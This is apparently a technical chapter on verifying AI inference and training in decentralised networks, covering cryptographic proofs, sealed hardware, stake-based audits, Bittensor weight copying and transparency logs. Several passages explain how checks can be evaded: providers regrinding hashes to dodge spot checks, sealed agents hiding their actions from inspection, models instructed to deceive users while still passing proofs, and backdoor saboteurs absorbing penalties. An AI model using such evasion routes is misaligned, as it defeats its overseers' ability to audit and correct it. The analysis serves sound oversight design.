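Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. A method called sumcheck can prove such a sum without the checker having to add it up. Take the vectors (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 0, 1, 3), whose products add up to 17. The prover draws a straight line from each number in the first half of a vector to its counterpart in the second half. At position $t$ along these lines, the vectors are $(1+2t,\ 2+2t)$ and $(2-t,\ 3t)$, and their products add up to

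$$g(t) = (1+2t)(2-t) + (2+2t)(3t) = 2 + 9t + 4t^2$$

The prover sends $g$, and the checker confirms that $g(0)+g(1) = 2+15 = 17$. The checker then picks a random $t$, say 5, and computes $g(5) = 147$. The prover must then show that the products of (11, 12) and (−3, 15) add up to 147, which is the same task at half the length. After one more round, each vector is a single number, and the prover reveals both by opening its commitments.

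A prover who falsely claimed 18 would have to send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of $t$, and the checker has billions to choose from, so the prover will almost certainly have another false sum to defend. The last opening then exposes the false claim. A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The same method can check a whole matrix product, and Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that the prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the matrices.

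Other parts of the network can't be written as sums of products. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. For such functions, proof systems use a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. Solberg's table has about 67 million rows, and one proof for a 32-billion-weight model reading 4,096 tokens makes 108 billion lookups.

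Many of these lookups come from attention, the part of the network that compares each token with all earlier ones. Every comparison adds a probability that the prover must commit to and look up. One sequence of 16,384 tokens therefore took Solberg 398 seconds to prove, while four sequences of 4,096 tokens, the same total, took 253. The intermediate values also take up a lot of memory. Xia and colleagues cite a proof of one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-weight model that needed 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. It fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover worked through one layer at a time.

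### What it costs to prove a reply

In January 2025, Ong and colleagues estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days and checking the proof another 18. Verde's designers estimated that such proofs require at least 10,000 times the original computation. By November 2026, the best systems had reduced that overhead to between 40 and 95 times.

The largest model whose replies have been proved so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for any one token. Anthropic proved the replies with FlashProve, which it released as open-source research code in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 on one. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, but one commitment covers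 about 16 million requests. The proving took 72 to 94 times as much chip time as ordinary software needed to process the same text.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Under 0.2 MB | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, 17 billion active | About 110 tokens a second | 19 MB | Help Net Security |
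| Attestable | 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second | 4.6–8.3 MB | Xia and colleagues, citing the company |

The last three systems ran on a single recent graphics chip. Sable's 4,096-token proof cost 6.4 cents at public rental prices. It took 50 times as long as Solberg's own software needed to produce the same text, and about 90 times as long as a faster standard program. The Attestable figures deserve less weight because they come from a start-up's blog post, and the company labels them alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

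The systems differ in what they prove. FlashProve's main benchmark checks one generated token per request. FlashProve can also check every token of a reply, apparently with no measurable loss of speed, but against a looser standard. Sable checks every token, the random choices between tokens and the point where the reply stops. However, Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. That matters little for a network that has already published its model, as Covenant AI has.

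All of these results come from experiments by the systems' own developers. FlashProve's team also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that its protocol is sound. But the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, and a mistake in the code could let a false proof through.

### Proving the model that people use

Both FlashProve and Sable prove an integer version of the model, because floating-point rounding varies from machine to machine. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated by ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's top choice at every token. An honest provider running the usual software would therefore fail an exact check.

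The provider can avoid this problem by serving the integer version to everyone. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original model 86 per cent of the time. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, it scores 81.8 per cent, compared with 83.2 for the original. With 32 requests at once, it generates text about a fifth more slowly than a common 8-bit version. These losses are modest, but the common 8-bit version loses almost no accuracy, so the provider would give users a slightly worse model in return for proof.

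Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes leaving the serving software alone. This is a separate project from Anthropic's, by an independent researcher. The provider records its floating-point computation as it runs, commits to the record, and then proves that randomly chosen blocks are correct within a rounding tolerance. In the standard version, a hash of the provider's own commitments chooses the blocks, so no auditor has to take part. But a dishonest provider can change a few irrelevant bits and draw again until it likes the selection. Suppose it faked half the work. Each sampled block then has an even chance of catching it, and Song requires 105 samples from each of three groups. Even if the provider draws $2^{64}$ times, its chance of getting past one group is at most

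$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}$$

The guarantee does not, however, cover a provider who fakes slightly less than half of the work. Lowering that threshold to 10 per cent requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, so a proof takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Song argues that the usual ways to save money, such as substituting a smaller model, affect nearly every block. That is plausible for a commercial service but, as with other spot checks, less reassuring against a saboteur. The evidence so far is also thin. The main proof covered a model with 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds.

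### Proofs of training

A proof of training has to cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the change in the weights. The best results are for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step on models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 100 steps would take 3.4 to 6.9 hours. ReplayAudit's spot check of a 100-step run took under three minutes, but its auditor could see the data.

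Cryptographically proving the full training of a large model from scratch is well out of reach. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 mechanisms. Some systems therefore prove something narrower. One proves that every training step limited the influence of each example and added the declared amount of random noise, which is how differential privacy protects individual records. This would suit the hospital, but it has only worked on models of up to 11 million weights.

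*zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers only the finished model. The prover shows that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed level of performance on text that the auditor chooses, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of training steps. For a 13-billion-weight model, the estimate is 131 seconds for 512 tokens. The researchers got this figure by adding up the times of separate operations on synthetic data, and did not time a complete audit. A model can perform well on the auditor's text and still contain a backdoor that the text doesn't trigger.

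Like a replay, even a full proof couldn't show whether the hospital's records were genuine.

### How sealed hardware works

Engineers call sealed hardware a trusted execution environment. The processor gives a program its own region of memory, which neither the operating system nor the machine's administrator can read. The processor also computes a hash of the program's code, called the measurement, as it loads the program.

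To check what the machine is running, a remote user sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs and returns an attestation containing the measurement, the random number and a public key that the program has just created. The random number prevents the owner from passing off an old attestation as a new one. The public key lets the user send encrypted data that only the sealed program can read.

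The user checks the signature through a chain of certificates that links the key in the chip to the chip maker's public root key. The user then compares the measurement with the hash of the program they expected. This comparison is useful only if someone has published the source code and other people can compile it into a file with exactly that hash. For a large model, the accelerator (the graphics chip that does most of the computation) also needs an attestation and an encrypted link to the main processor.

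The chip runs the ordinary model in its usual number format, so nobody has to build an integer version or repeat the work many times. The overhead comes mainly from encrypting data as they move between chips. Xia and colleagues describe the approach as fast but dependent on trust in the manufacturer. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect both a company's weights and its users' data.

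Song objects that an attestation is only as trustworthy as the maker's root keys, the maker's firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks. Only certain chips support attestation, so a network of assorted gaming cards would probably have to exclude many participants. Researchers have also published attacks that require physical access to the machine, and chip makers have generally replied that they do not promise protection against such attacks.

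That reply is reasonable for a cloud company with guards and locked racks, but in distributed AI the person with physical access is often the participant whom the others want to check. Ansari argues that since no hardware can be completely tamper-proof, it should show signs of tampering, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. Distributed AI would then need people to inspect the hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that doesn't require both sides to trust the same chip, but its first requirement is a guarded building with controlled access, which nobody can provide for machines in thousands of spare rooms.

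### Choosing between them

| | Cryptographic proof | Sealed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| What users must trust | The cryptography and the checking software | The chip maker, its firmware and the machine's physical security |
| Cost | 40–95 times ordinary inference; about 1,000 times for a fine-tuning step | Mainly the encryption of data between chips |
| Who can't see private data | The checker, if the proof is zero-knowledge | The checker and the machine's owner |
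| Model size | 400 billion weights for inference, 13 billion for a fine-tuning step | Whatever fits on the sealed chips |

The difference in privacy matters most when strangers run a model for someone else. The machines that handle a *Petals* user's prompt could each prove that they ran their layers correctly, but their owners could still see the data, because a prover has to work on the data itself. Sealed hardware could hide the data from the owners. The hospital trains on its own machines and wants to convince outsiders, so a proof would suit it better if producing one were practical.

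Neither cryptographic proofs nor sealed hardware fully protects against a powerful opponent. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for overseeing models in use and rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself.

### Sealing against inspection

An attestation identifies the code but gives little information about what the code is doing. An AI agent may run on a generic server program that loads the agent's weights, instructions and memory after starting. Unless the program hashes those files and reports the hashes, the attestation looks the same whether the agent is booking flights or committing fraud. Even a full set of hashes would help only someone who already had copies of the files, and it wouldn't show what the agent later did with them.

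Sealed hardware still leaks some information. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips were. Accuracy falls when several providers share the training, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against people trying to evade them. At best, an outsider would learn that a sealed machine is training a model, but not which model or on what data.

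An investigator can't add monitoring later without changing the program's measurement. Users who check the measurement will refuse to send data to the new version, and the new version can't use any stored keys that depend on the old measurement. The designers could include a way to install updates, but whoever controls the updates could also install code that copies out the patient records, which the sealing was meant to prevent.

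Reporting therefore has to be part of the program from the start. A sealed agent could publish hashes of its weights and instructions, keep a signed log of its payments and tool calls, and encrypt the details so that an auditor can read them only if several key-holders agree. It could also stop working when its reports no longer get through. Sealing then helps oversight because outsiders can verify that the reporting code is running, and the owner can't secretly edit the log as they could on an ordinary server. This argument is based on how attestation works, and the design still depends on its designers having anticipated what needs to be reported.

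Zero-knowledge proofs also hide information. In Song's design, a provider commits to its instructions for the model and proves that it used them without revealing them. If those instructions tell the model to deceive its users, every proof will still pass. But the provider has a readable copy, which a court could order it to hand over. Anyone could then check that copy against the commitment to confirm that the provider hadn't substituted a more innocent version. With a sealed agent that pays for its own server, there may be nobody with a copy to hand over.

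## Rewards and penalties that keep checkers honest

Replays and proofs help only if somebody checks them. A company can employ auditors and fire those who don't do their job, but a network without an operator has to pay strangers to check other strangers. Its main way to punish either group is to take money they have deposited.

### How large the stake must be

Suppose a participant gains $g$ by cheating on a job, for example by running a cheaper model than the customer paid for. An auditor checks the job with probability $p$. A cheat who escapes keeps $g$, while one who fails an audit forfeits it and loses a stake $S$ as well. On average, cheating brings in

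$$(1-p)g - pS$$

which is a loss when

$$S > \frac{g(1-p)}{p}$$

To deter cheating that would gain $10, the stake must exceed $190 if auditors check 5 per cent of jobs and $990 if they check 1 per cent. Honest participants have to lock up the same amount, so auditing fewer jobs makes it more expensive to take part.

Many AI services pay the provider before any audit, so a provider that cheats keeps the $10 even if it is caught. The threshold then rises to $g/p$, or $200 and $1,000. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, show that even this isn't enough when a provider does many jobs on the same stake and each offence costs only a fraction of it. If the fraction is 20 per cent and auditors check 1 per cent of jobs, a stake of $5,000 makes the average penalty for cheating exactly $10. After the first fine, the stake falls to $4,000 and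 the average penalty to $8, so cheating then earns an average profit of $2 per job.

The stake in this example would have to be at least $5,190 to deter a provider with a 95 per cent chance of staying for another round. The required stake grows without limit as that chance approaches 100 per cent. Shang and colleagues estimate that constant cheating would add 5.4 to 8.2 per cent to a provider's earnings under EigenAI's rules, and less under those of two similar protocols. They calculated these figures from prices and protocol settings, not from observed cheating. The estimates may be too low, because the exit rates the researchers quote (0.5 to 1.5 per cent a day) imply that providers stay longer than the calculation assumes.

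Shang and colleagues propose auditing suspicious providers more often, fining those with bad records more heavily and keeping stakes at risk for a while after a provider asks to leave. Taking the whole stake at the first offence would also deter cheating, but a false alarm would then ruin an honest provider. In their simulation, with a base fine of 20 per cent, the most profitable steady cheat still earned about 3 per cent more than an honest provider. Raising the base fine to 30 per cent removed that gain.

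### The verifier's dilemma

These sums take the audit rate as given, but in an open network the checkers decide how much to check. Suppose a check costs $c$ and earns a reward $R$ only if it uncovers a cheat. If a share $q$ of jobs is false, a check returns $qR - c$ on average, so checking pays only when

$$q > \frac{c}{R}$$

If a check costs $1 and finding a false job earns $100, checkers lose money unless more than 1 per cent of jobs are false. If everyone is honest, nobody has a financial reason to check, and once nobody checks, cheating is safe again. A forum post, *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, sums up the argument made by Felten, a computer scientist: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police." This problem is known as the verifier's dilemma, and *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) discusses it in blockchains generally.

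In this simple model, the cheating rate settles at about $c/R$. A larger stake doesn't lower that rate if the reward stays the same; it only allows checkers to check less often. With a $10 gain and a $990 stake, cheating breaks even when checkers check 1 per cent of jobs. Doubling the stake roughly halves the share they need to check, but 1 per cent of jobs are still false.

Cheating becomes rarer if checks get cheaper or rewards get larger, and a network can fund larger rewards from the stakes it confiscates. *EigenAI* divides a convicted operator's stake between the challenger and the verifiers who confirm the offence. If the challenger received half of a $990 stake and a check cost $1, the rate of cheating would settle at about 0.2 per cent. *EigenAI* argues that cheating loses money at any reasonable rate of challenges. That may be true, but the rate of challenges depends on whether challenging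 is profitable, which is the problem the dilemma describes.

### Paying checkers when nobody cheats

A network can plant its own errors among the real results. In the example above, if it plants them in 2 per cent of jobs, a diligent checker earns an average of $2 per check even if every participant is honest. The network can spend less by paying a flat fee slightly above $1 for each check and fining anyone who approves a planted error. Skipping a check saves $1, so at a 2 per cent planting rate the fine has to exceed $50.

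Someone has to create these errors and keep their locations secret, which gives them some of the power of a central operator. Customers could plant the errors themselves by putting false results in their own orders and committing to the correct answers beforehand. The errors also have to resemble real cheating, or checkers will learn to recognize them and skip checking everything else. The case for planting errors here rests on arithmetic, which doesn't establish how well the method would work if checkers shared information.

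Without planted errors, checkers paid a flat fee have an incentive to approve everything unread. Networks often respond by comparing checkers with one another. In an example from *VeriLLM* (2025), a protocol for checking language-model outputs, each verifier whose result falls in the accepted group earns 6 units and each one who disagrees loses 2. The supporting proof assumes that each verifier is honest with a probability above one half, independently of the others. Friends who coordinate their answers, or one person with several keys, would break that assumption.

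Another approach is to let anyone object. *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?* (Li and Dahmani, 2023) describes a training market in which validators score finished models, and a score stands unless someone challenges it within a set period. Any participant can challenge a score and earns a reward if the challenge succeeds. One willing challenger is enough, but that challenger still earns nothing when all the scores are right. Open challenges therefore work best when somebody, such as a customer who needs the model to work, has another reason to check. *EigenAI* adds light audits, in which a few randomly chosen machines recompute an answer for a small bounty. Nobody can lose a stake through these audits, but they keep some checking going when there are no disputes.

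### Copied scores on Bittensor

Bittensor, the blockchain that Covenant-72B used, has paid strangers to judge AI work for years. It consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of task, where miners do the work and validators score it. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets in March 2026. Of a subnet's newly issued coins, 41 per cent go to its miners, 41 per cent to its validators and 18 per cent to its owner. A validator earns more if it has a larger stake and if its scores are close to the stake-weighted median.

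That rule made copying profitable. Suppose three validators with equal stakes give a miner scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A fourth who waits for their scores and submits the median, 0.7, matches the consensus without looking at the miner's work. A copier who does this for every miner stays closer to the consensus than honest validators, who each disagree with it somewhere. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, a documentation page updated in August 2026, acknowledges that many large copiers used to earn higher returns than any single honest validator. This evidence is unusually good because it comes from live use and Bittensor had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

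The remedy is for validators to submit encrypted scores that become readable only after a delay, so copiers have to work from old ones. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the foundation that developed the network, analysed this approach. A companion paper, Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), aimed to make the penalty large enough that copiers would rather do the scoring themselves or delegate their stake to someone who does.

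Temporarily hiding scores deters copying only if the miners' relative quality changes before the scores are revealed. Bittensor concedes that if the ranking doesn't change, old scores remain accurate enough to copy at a profit. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes a staking firm's claim that the copiers' advantage is now negligible. The firm was promoting its own service, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

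### Stake, quality and pay

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), the main empirical study of the network's rewards, analysed 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. It measured how closely stake, reward and a performance score moved together within each subnet, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship.

| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward | Stake and performance |
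|---|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80–0.95 | About 0.50 | 0.45–0.65 |
| Miners | 0.50–0.80 | 0.10–0.30 | About 0 |

Lui and Sun conclude that pay overwhelmingly follows stake and that quality counts for little. The link to stake is unsurprising for validators, because the formula multiplies their rewards by their stake. The performance score for validators measures agreement with the median, so a validator that skilfully copied others would score very well, and the score can't show whether the network rewards good judgement.

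The result for miners is more worrying but harder to interpret. In the formula that Lui and Sun reproduce, a miner's pay depends on the validators' scores and stakes, not on the miner's own stake. Part of the correlation between miners' stake and pay may therefore arise because successful miners keep their earnings as stake. The low correlation between performance and pay is still a bad sign, even though validators also supply the performance score. Lui and Sun both work at FLock.io, another decentralised-AI project. Their data stop the day before a major change to how the network values subnets, so the figures may not hold today.

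They also recalculated past miner rewards under different rules. Ranking miners entirely by performance score raised the correlation between performance and pay by up to 0.36 but almost eliminated the link between stake and pay. This calculation assumes that nobody would have behaved differently under the new rule, even though rewards are meant to change behaviour.

### Voting on a model's reasoning

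*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies similar incentives to the harder task of judging whether an AI system's written reasoning is sound. The framework splits the reasoning into segments and sends each one to programs, language models or human experts, depending on its difficulty. Auditors commit to a hashed vote before seeing anyone else's, and a segment passes if votes carrying about two-thirds of the stake approve it.

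A human auditor earns 6 units for agreeing with the consensus and, after disagreeing, loses 8 with a probability of up to one half. Huang and colleagues assume that honest experts are wrong 30 per cent of the time, so an honest expert earns on average at least

$$0.7 \times 6 - 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 8 = 3$$

units per segment. A malicious auditor who always votes against the consensus loses 4. Over a day of 1,440 segments, they calculate, an honest auditor is almost certain to make a profit and a malicious one to make a loss.

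However, the calculation leaves out lazy auditors, who approve everything unread. If 90 per cent of segments pass, a lazy auditor earns $0.9 \times 6 - 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 8 = 5$ units, more than the honest expert. With these numbers, the lazy auditor earns more whenever over 70 per cent of segments pass. Hiding the votes doesn't help, because a lazy auditor doesn't need to see them, but planting errors in the segments might.

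Huang and colleagues' example of a panel of five experts also contains a mistake. With 30 per cent honest error, 10 per cent malicious members and four correct votes needed, they give the probability of a correct result as 84.7 per cent, but their formula gives about 39 per cent.

In benchmark tests, the whole framework judged 72.4 per cent of cases correctly, 4 to 18 per cent better than the comparison methods, and it withstood the corruption of 20 per cent of auditors. These experiments suggest that splitting up the audit is useful, but they don't test whether the payments would keep real auditors honest.

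### Where deterrence breaks down

Penalties deter best when the offence is easy to prove. Ethereum takes stake from validators who sign two conflicting messages, and the two signatures are enough to prove the offence. *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021) describes a reward for whoever submits this proof. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) found only 248 such penalties between the chain's launch and May 2023. In 81 per cent of cases, the penalty followed within ten slots, the short intervals in which validators add blocks.

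This live record shows that automatic penalties can work quickly, but a low count could mean either that the penalties deterred cheating or that few participants wanted to cheat. Comparable counts for AI networks are hard to find. Rerunning a computation can show that a provider ran the wrong one, but no pair of signatures can prove that advice was bad or data harmful. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a blockchain alone can't determine whether a model's reasoning is correct or its use of a tool is safe.

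Colluding checkers escape the penalty if they control the verdict. *STAKESURE* (2024) points out that bribed validators whose attack succeeds keep their stakes, because the version of the record that everyone follows doesn't punish them. Ethereum takes at least 1/32 of an offender's deposit, and more when many validators offend together, according to *Is Ethereum Proof of Stake Sustainable?* (2023). These penalties make a failed conspiracy expensive but don't help against a successful one. In EigenAI, a conviction needs about two-thirds of a committee, so a bloc with slightly more than a third of the votes can protect a cheat. Shang and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem for their scheme.

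Penalties that rely on a bad record work only if identities are hard to replace, because otherwise a cheat can abandon one key and return with another. The usual defence against Sybil identities is to require stake, which helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. To prevent majority takeovers, Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above a fixed limit per wallet, but a large holder could get round the limit by dividing the money among many wallets.

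The calculations so far apply to someone who cheats for money. A saboteur who wants to plant a backdoor may accept losing the stake as the price of the attack. At a 1 per cent audit rate, the $990 stake that deters a $10 fraud costs the saboteur an average of $9.90 per attempt, and 99 per cent of attempts go unaudited. If success were worth $1 million to the attacker, the stake would have to exceed $99 million, and honest participants would have to deposit that much too. No stake can deter someone willing to accept any loss. Against such a person, the network can only catch the bad work before anyone uses it or limit the damage that one participant can do.

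## Shared records that no participant can rewrite

When bad work gets past the checkers, someone has to find out which update did the damage and which participant sent it. That requires a record the culprit can't edit. If one company keeps the record on its own server, the company can change it, and so can anyone who breaks in. An append-only log is a list whose keeper can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without readers being able to tell.

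### Building the log

Suppose a log holds seven entries, each recording one update in a training run. The keeper hashes every entry to get $h_1$ to $h_7$, then hashes neighbours together in pairs until only one hash is left:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_{12}&=H(h_1,h_2) \qquad h_{34}=H(h_3,h_4) \qquad h_{56}=H(h_5,h_6)\\
h_{1..4}&=H(h_{12},h_{34}) \qquad h_{5..7}=H(h_{56},h_7)\\
\text{root}&=H(h_{1..4},h_{5..7})
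\end{aligned}
$$

The seventh hash has no neighbour at first, so it moves up a level unchanged. This structure is a Merkle tree. The keeper signs the root together with the number of entries and publishes both. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) uses this layout for public logs of website certificates.

To show that entry 4 is in the log, the keeper sends a reader the hashes $h_3$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5..7}$. The reader hashes entry 4, combines the result with each of these in turn and compares the final hash with the signed root. If a single character of the entry were different, the two wouldn't match.

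This inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and every extra level doubles the number of entries that fit. A log of about one million entries ($2^{20}$ = 1,048,576) has 20 levels, so a proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. In a log of a billion entries, a proof takes 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a new log extends an old one. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had four entries, which was $h_{1..4}$. Now that the log has seven, the keeper sends $h_{5..7}$. The reader hashes the saved root with $h_{5..7}$ and checks that the result is the new root. If the keeper had altered entry 2 since then, the new tree would contain a different $h_{1..4}$, and the check would fail. Most other sizes need more hashes, but a log of a million entries never needs more than 21.

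### Witnesses against a double history

Both proofs end in a comparison with the root, so they protect readers only if everyone has the same root. A dishonest keeper could maintain two trees, showing a victim one that lists a poisoned checkpoint as a normal release and showing everyone else one that omits it. Each tree grows correctly, and every proof passes. Laurie and colleagues concede this and say users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

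Readers could compare roots with one another afterwards. A 2024 talk from transparency.dev, a project that promotes such logs, argued that this doesn't protect against a compromised system. If a victim installs malicious software before comparing roots, the software may disable the comparison.

Independent witnesses can make the comparison before anyone relies on the root. A witness stores the last root it signed for a log. When the keeper presents a new root, the witness signs it only if a consistency proof shows that the new log extends the old one. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, readers can require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof.

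The size of the quorum determines how many dishonest witnesses the keeper needs to get two conflicting histories accepted. Suppose readers accept a root only if 7 of 10 named witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, since 7 + 7 − 10 = 4. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting histories, so the keeper would need at least four dishonest witnesses. With a quorum of 5, the two groups might not overlap, and the keeper could get both histories accepted even if every witness were honest.

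The argument for this guarantee assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses. If anyone could join the list with a new key, an attacker could defeat the guarantee by adding many fake witnesses, known as Sybil identities. An early design from Sigsum, a logging project, lets each reader set a rule such as "at least $k$ of these ten named witnesses". Somebody still has to choose the witnesses, but a witness has much less power than an operator because it can't add entries.

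Witnesses also don't stop a keeper from hiding recent entries by serving an old root that they signed. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, a guide to building a small log of encryption keys, Valsorda left this gap in his first version. His remedy is to check the dates on the witnesses' signatures.

### When a blockchain is worth the cost

A public blockchain is another way to give everyone the same root. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a log of AI agents' actions that uses one. Their program groups every 100 actions into a tree and writes only the tree's root and a link to the previous root on the blockchain. At the prices they assume, logging 100,000 actions costs $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

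An intruder can rewrite the latest entries until the program publishes a root. At one action a second, publishing after every 100 actions leaves up to 100 seconds of entries exposed. Publishing after every 10 actions cuts this to 10 seconds but makes the log ten times as expensive.

Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is justified when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral record keeper, such as when two companies' agents deal with each other for the first time. For a company's internal audits, a chain of hashes on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. Parties who have already chosen an auditor may do better with an ordinary public log or a timestamping service. This advice seems sound, but the researchers reached it by reasoning and didn't build the alternatives for comparison.

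The blockchain also has to be independent of the people in dispute. If one foundation controls a chain, as CVJ.ch says of Bittensor, the chain is hardly more neutral than a log that the foundation keeps itself. The blockchain doesn't store the records behind a root, so the root is useless as evidence if nobody kept them. Digital Bazaar's *cel spec*, a specification for event logs, criticizes central witnesses for concentrating power, and blockchains because they can waste energy or concentrate capital.

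### Certificate Transparency and the 1.1.1.1 case

The longest live test of these logs has been on the web. A browser confirms that it has reached the right site by checking a certificate signed by a certification authority. Any authority the browser trusts can sign a certificate for any site, so one careless or hacked authority puts every site at risk. In 2011, intruders used the keys of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to issue hundreds of false certificates.

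That attack prompted Certificate Transparency, a system of public Merkle logs for certificates. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless at least two logs have signed a promise to include it. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the site's owner can find it in the logs and have it revoked.

The 2025 case involved 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for the address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Someone with a matching private key who could intercept traffic might have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's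 systems did not. Fina said it had made the certificates for internal tests and destroyed the keys. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse but couldn't verify Fina's account.

All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but for about 18 months nobody raised the alarm. Fina cancelled five within about half an hour and four after several weeks. The other three were still valid when *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described the certificates on a public mailing list on 3 September. Cloudflare had already received two private reports, but its staff misjudged both. After Cloudflare declared an incident, Microsoft blocked the certificates the same day, and Fina cancelled the last of them within 19 hours.

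Valsorda writes that logs "are useless without monitoring", and *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) records an assumption that big hosting and content-delivery companies would monitor them for their clients. Cloudflare, one such company, runs logs and alerts customers when false certificates for their sites appear. But its alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses. It had also left alerts off for some of its own domains, because it issued so many certificates of its own that staff couldn't review all the notices.

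Cloudflare also admits that it was lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service don't, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked in those programs.

Finding readers may be harder for AI logs. Site owners have a reason to look for certificates that name their sites, but a record of a poisoned update doesn't name the people it will harm. The verifier's dilemma applies to reading logs too, so a network can't count on volunteers. It could pay monitors or automate part of the work. Google's Go Checksum Database, another log in live use, stores a hash for each version of each package it encounters in the Go programming language. The standard download tool automatically checks every package against that log, and outside services watch for unexpected entries.

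### Signed models and logs of training rounds

People who download a model from a stranger's server need to know that nobody has changed it. Sigstore, a signing service for software, links each signature to an identity such as an email account and records it in a public log. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has adapted this method to AI models. Its tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. If a thief used a development team's account to sign a poisoned version, the signature would be valid, but the team could find that signature in the log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) argues more generally that Sigstore's signatures are useful only with reliable identities and public records that people can monitor.

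A build record also records the inputs and program that produced a file. For a model, it would list hashes of the training data, the code and the starting checkpoint. IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2025), a draft internet standard, describes a log for signed statements of this kind about any product, although its examples come from software.

Joint training needs more detailed records, because many parties change the model in every round. Google's *Transparent Logging* advises designers to define a log's contents in one clear sentence. For a run like Covenant-72B, the sentence might be "every submitted update, with the validator's decision on it". Each entry would hold the participant's key and hashes of the update, the assigned text and the weights before and after the round. The log should include rejected updates, or the validator could shut out a rival without leaving a trace. Changes to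 the training recipe, such as the Covenant AI team's cut in step size, would need their own entries.

Such a log would be small. By the published averages, Covenant-72B had roughly 5,500 rounds with 24 submissions each, or about 135,000 updates. Their hashes would fit in under 5 megabytes, and an inclusion proof would take 576 bytes. But an investigator who wants to replay or remove a suspicious update needs the update itself. At about two gigabytes each, the updates would take up about 270 terabytes. A network could keep only a random sample, or delete updates after a fixed period, but it could not then examine some updates that later turned out to matter. The case for such a log is based on how its parts work rather than on a log already in use.

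### What to record about an agent's action

When an agent does something harmful, investigators need to know what it tried to do, what happened and who allowed it. Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight fields for each action. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) also want the record to show the permission behind an action and how an affected person can get it corrected. The table combines the two proposals, using the example of an agent that cancels a flight. Every record also needs an identifier, a time and the hash of the record before it.

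| Field | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Permission | The customer's request, whose tickets it covers and when it expires |
| Intended action | The tool and the details that the model proposed |
| Rule check | Which safety rules the software applied, their version and the result |
| Human approval | Who approved the cancellation, what they saw and their signature |
| Execution | The exact command sent to the airline |
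| Effect | The airline's reply and the refund |
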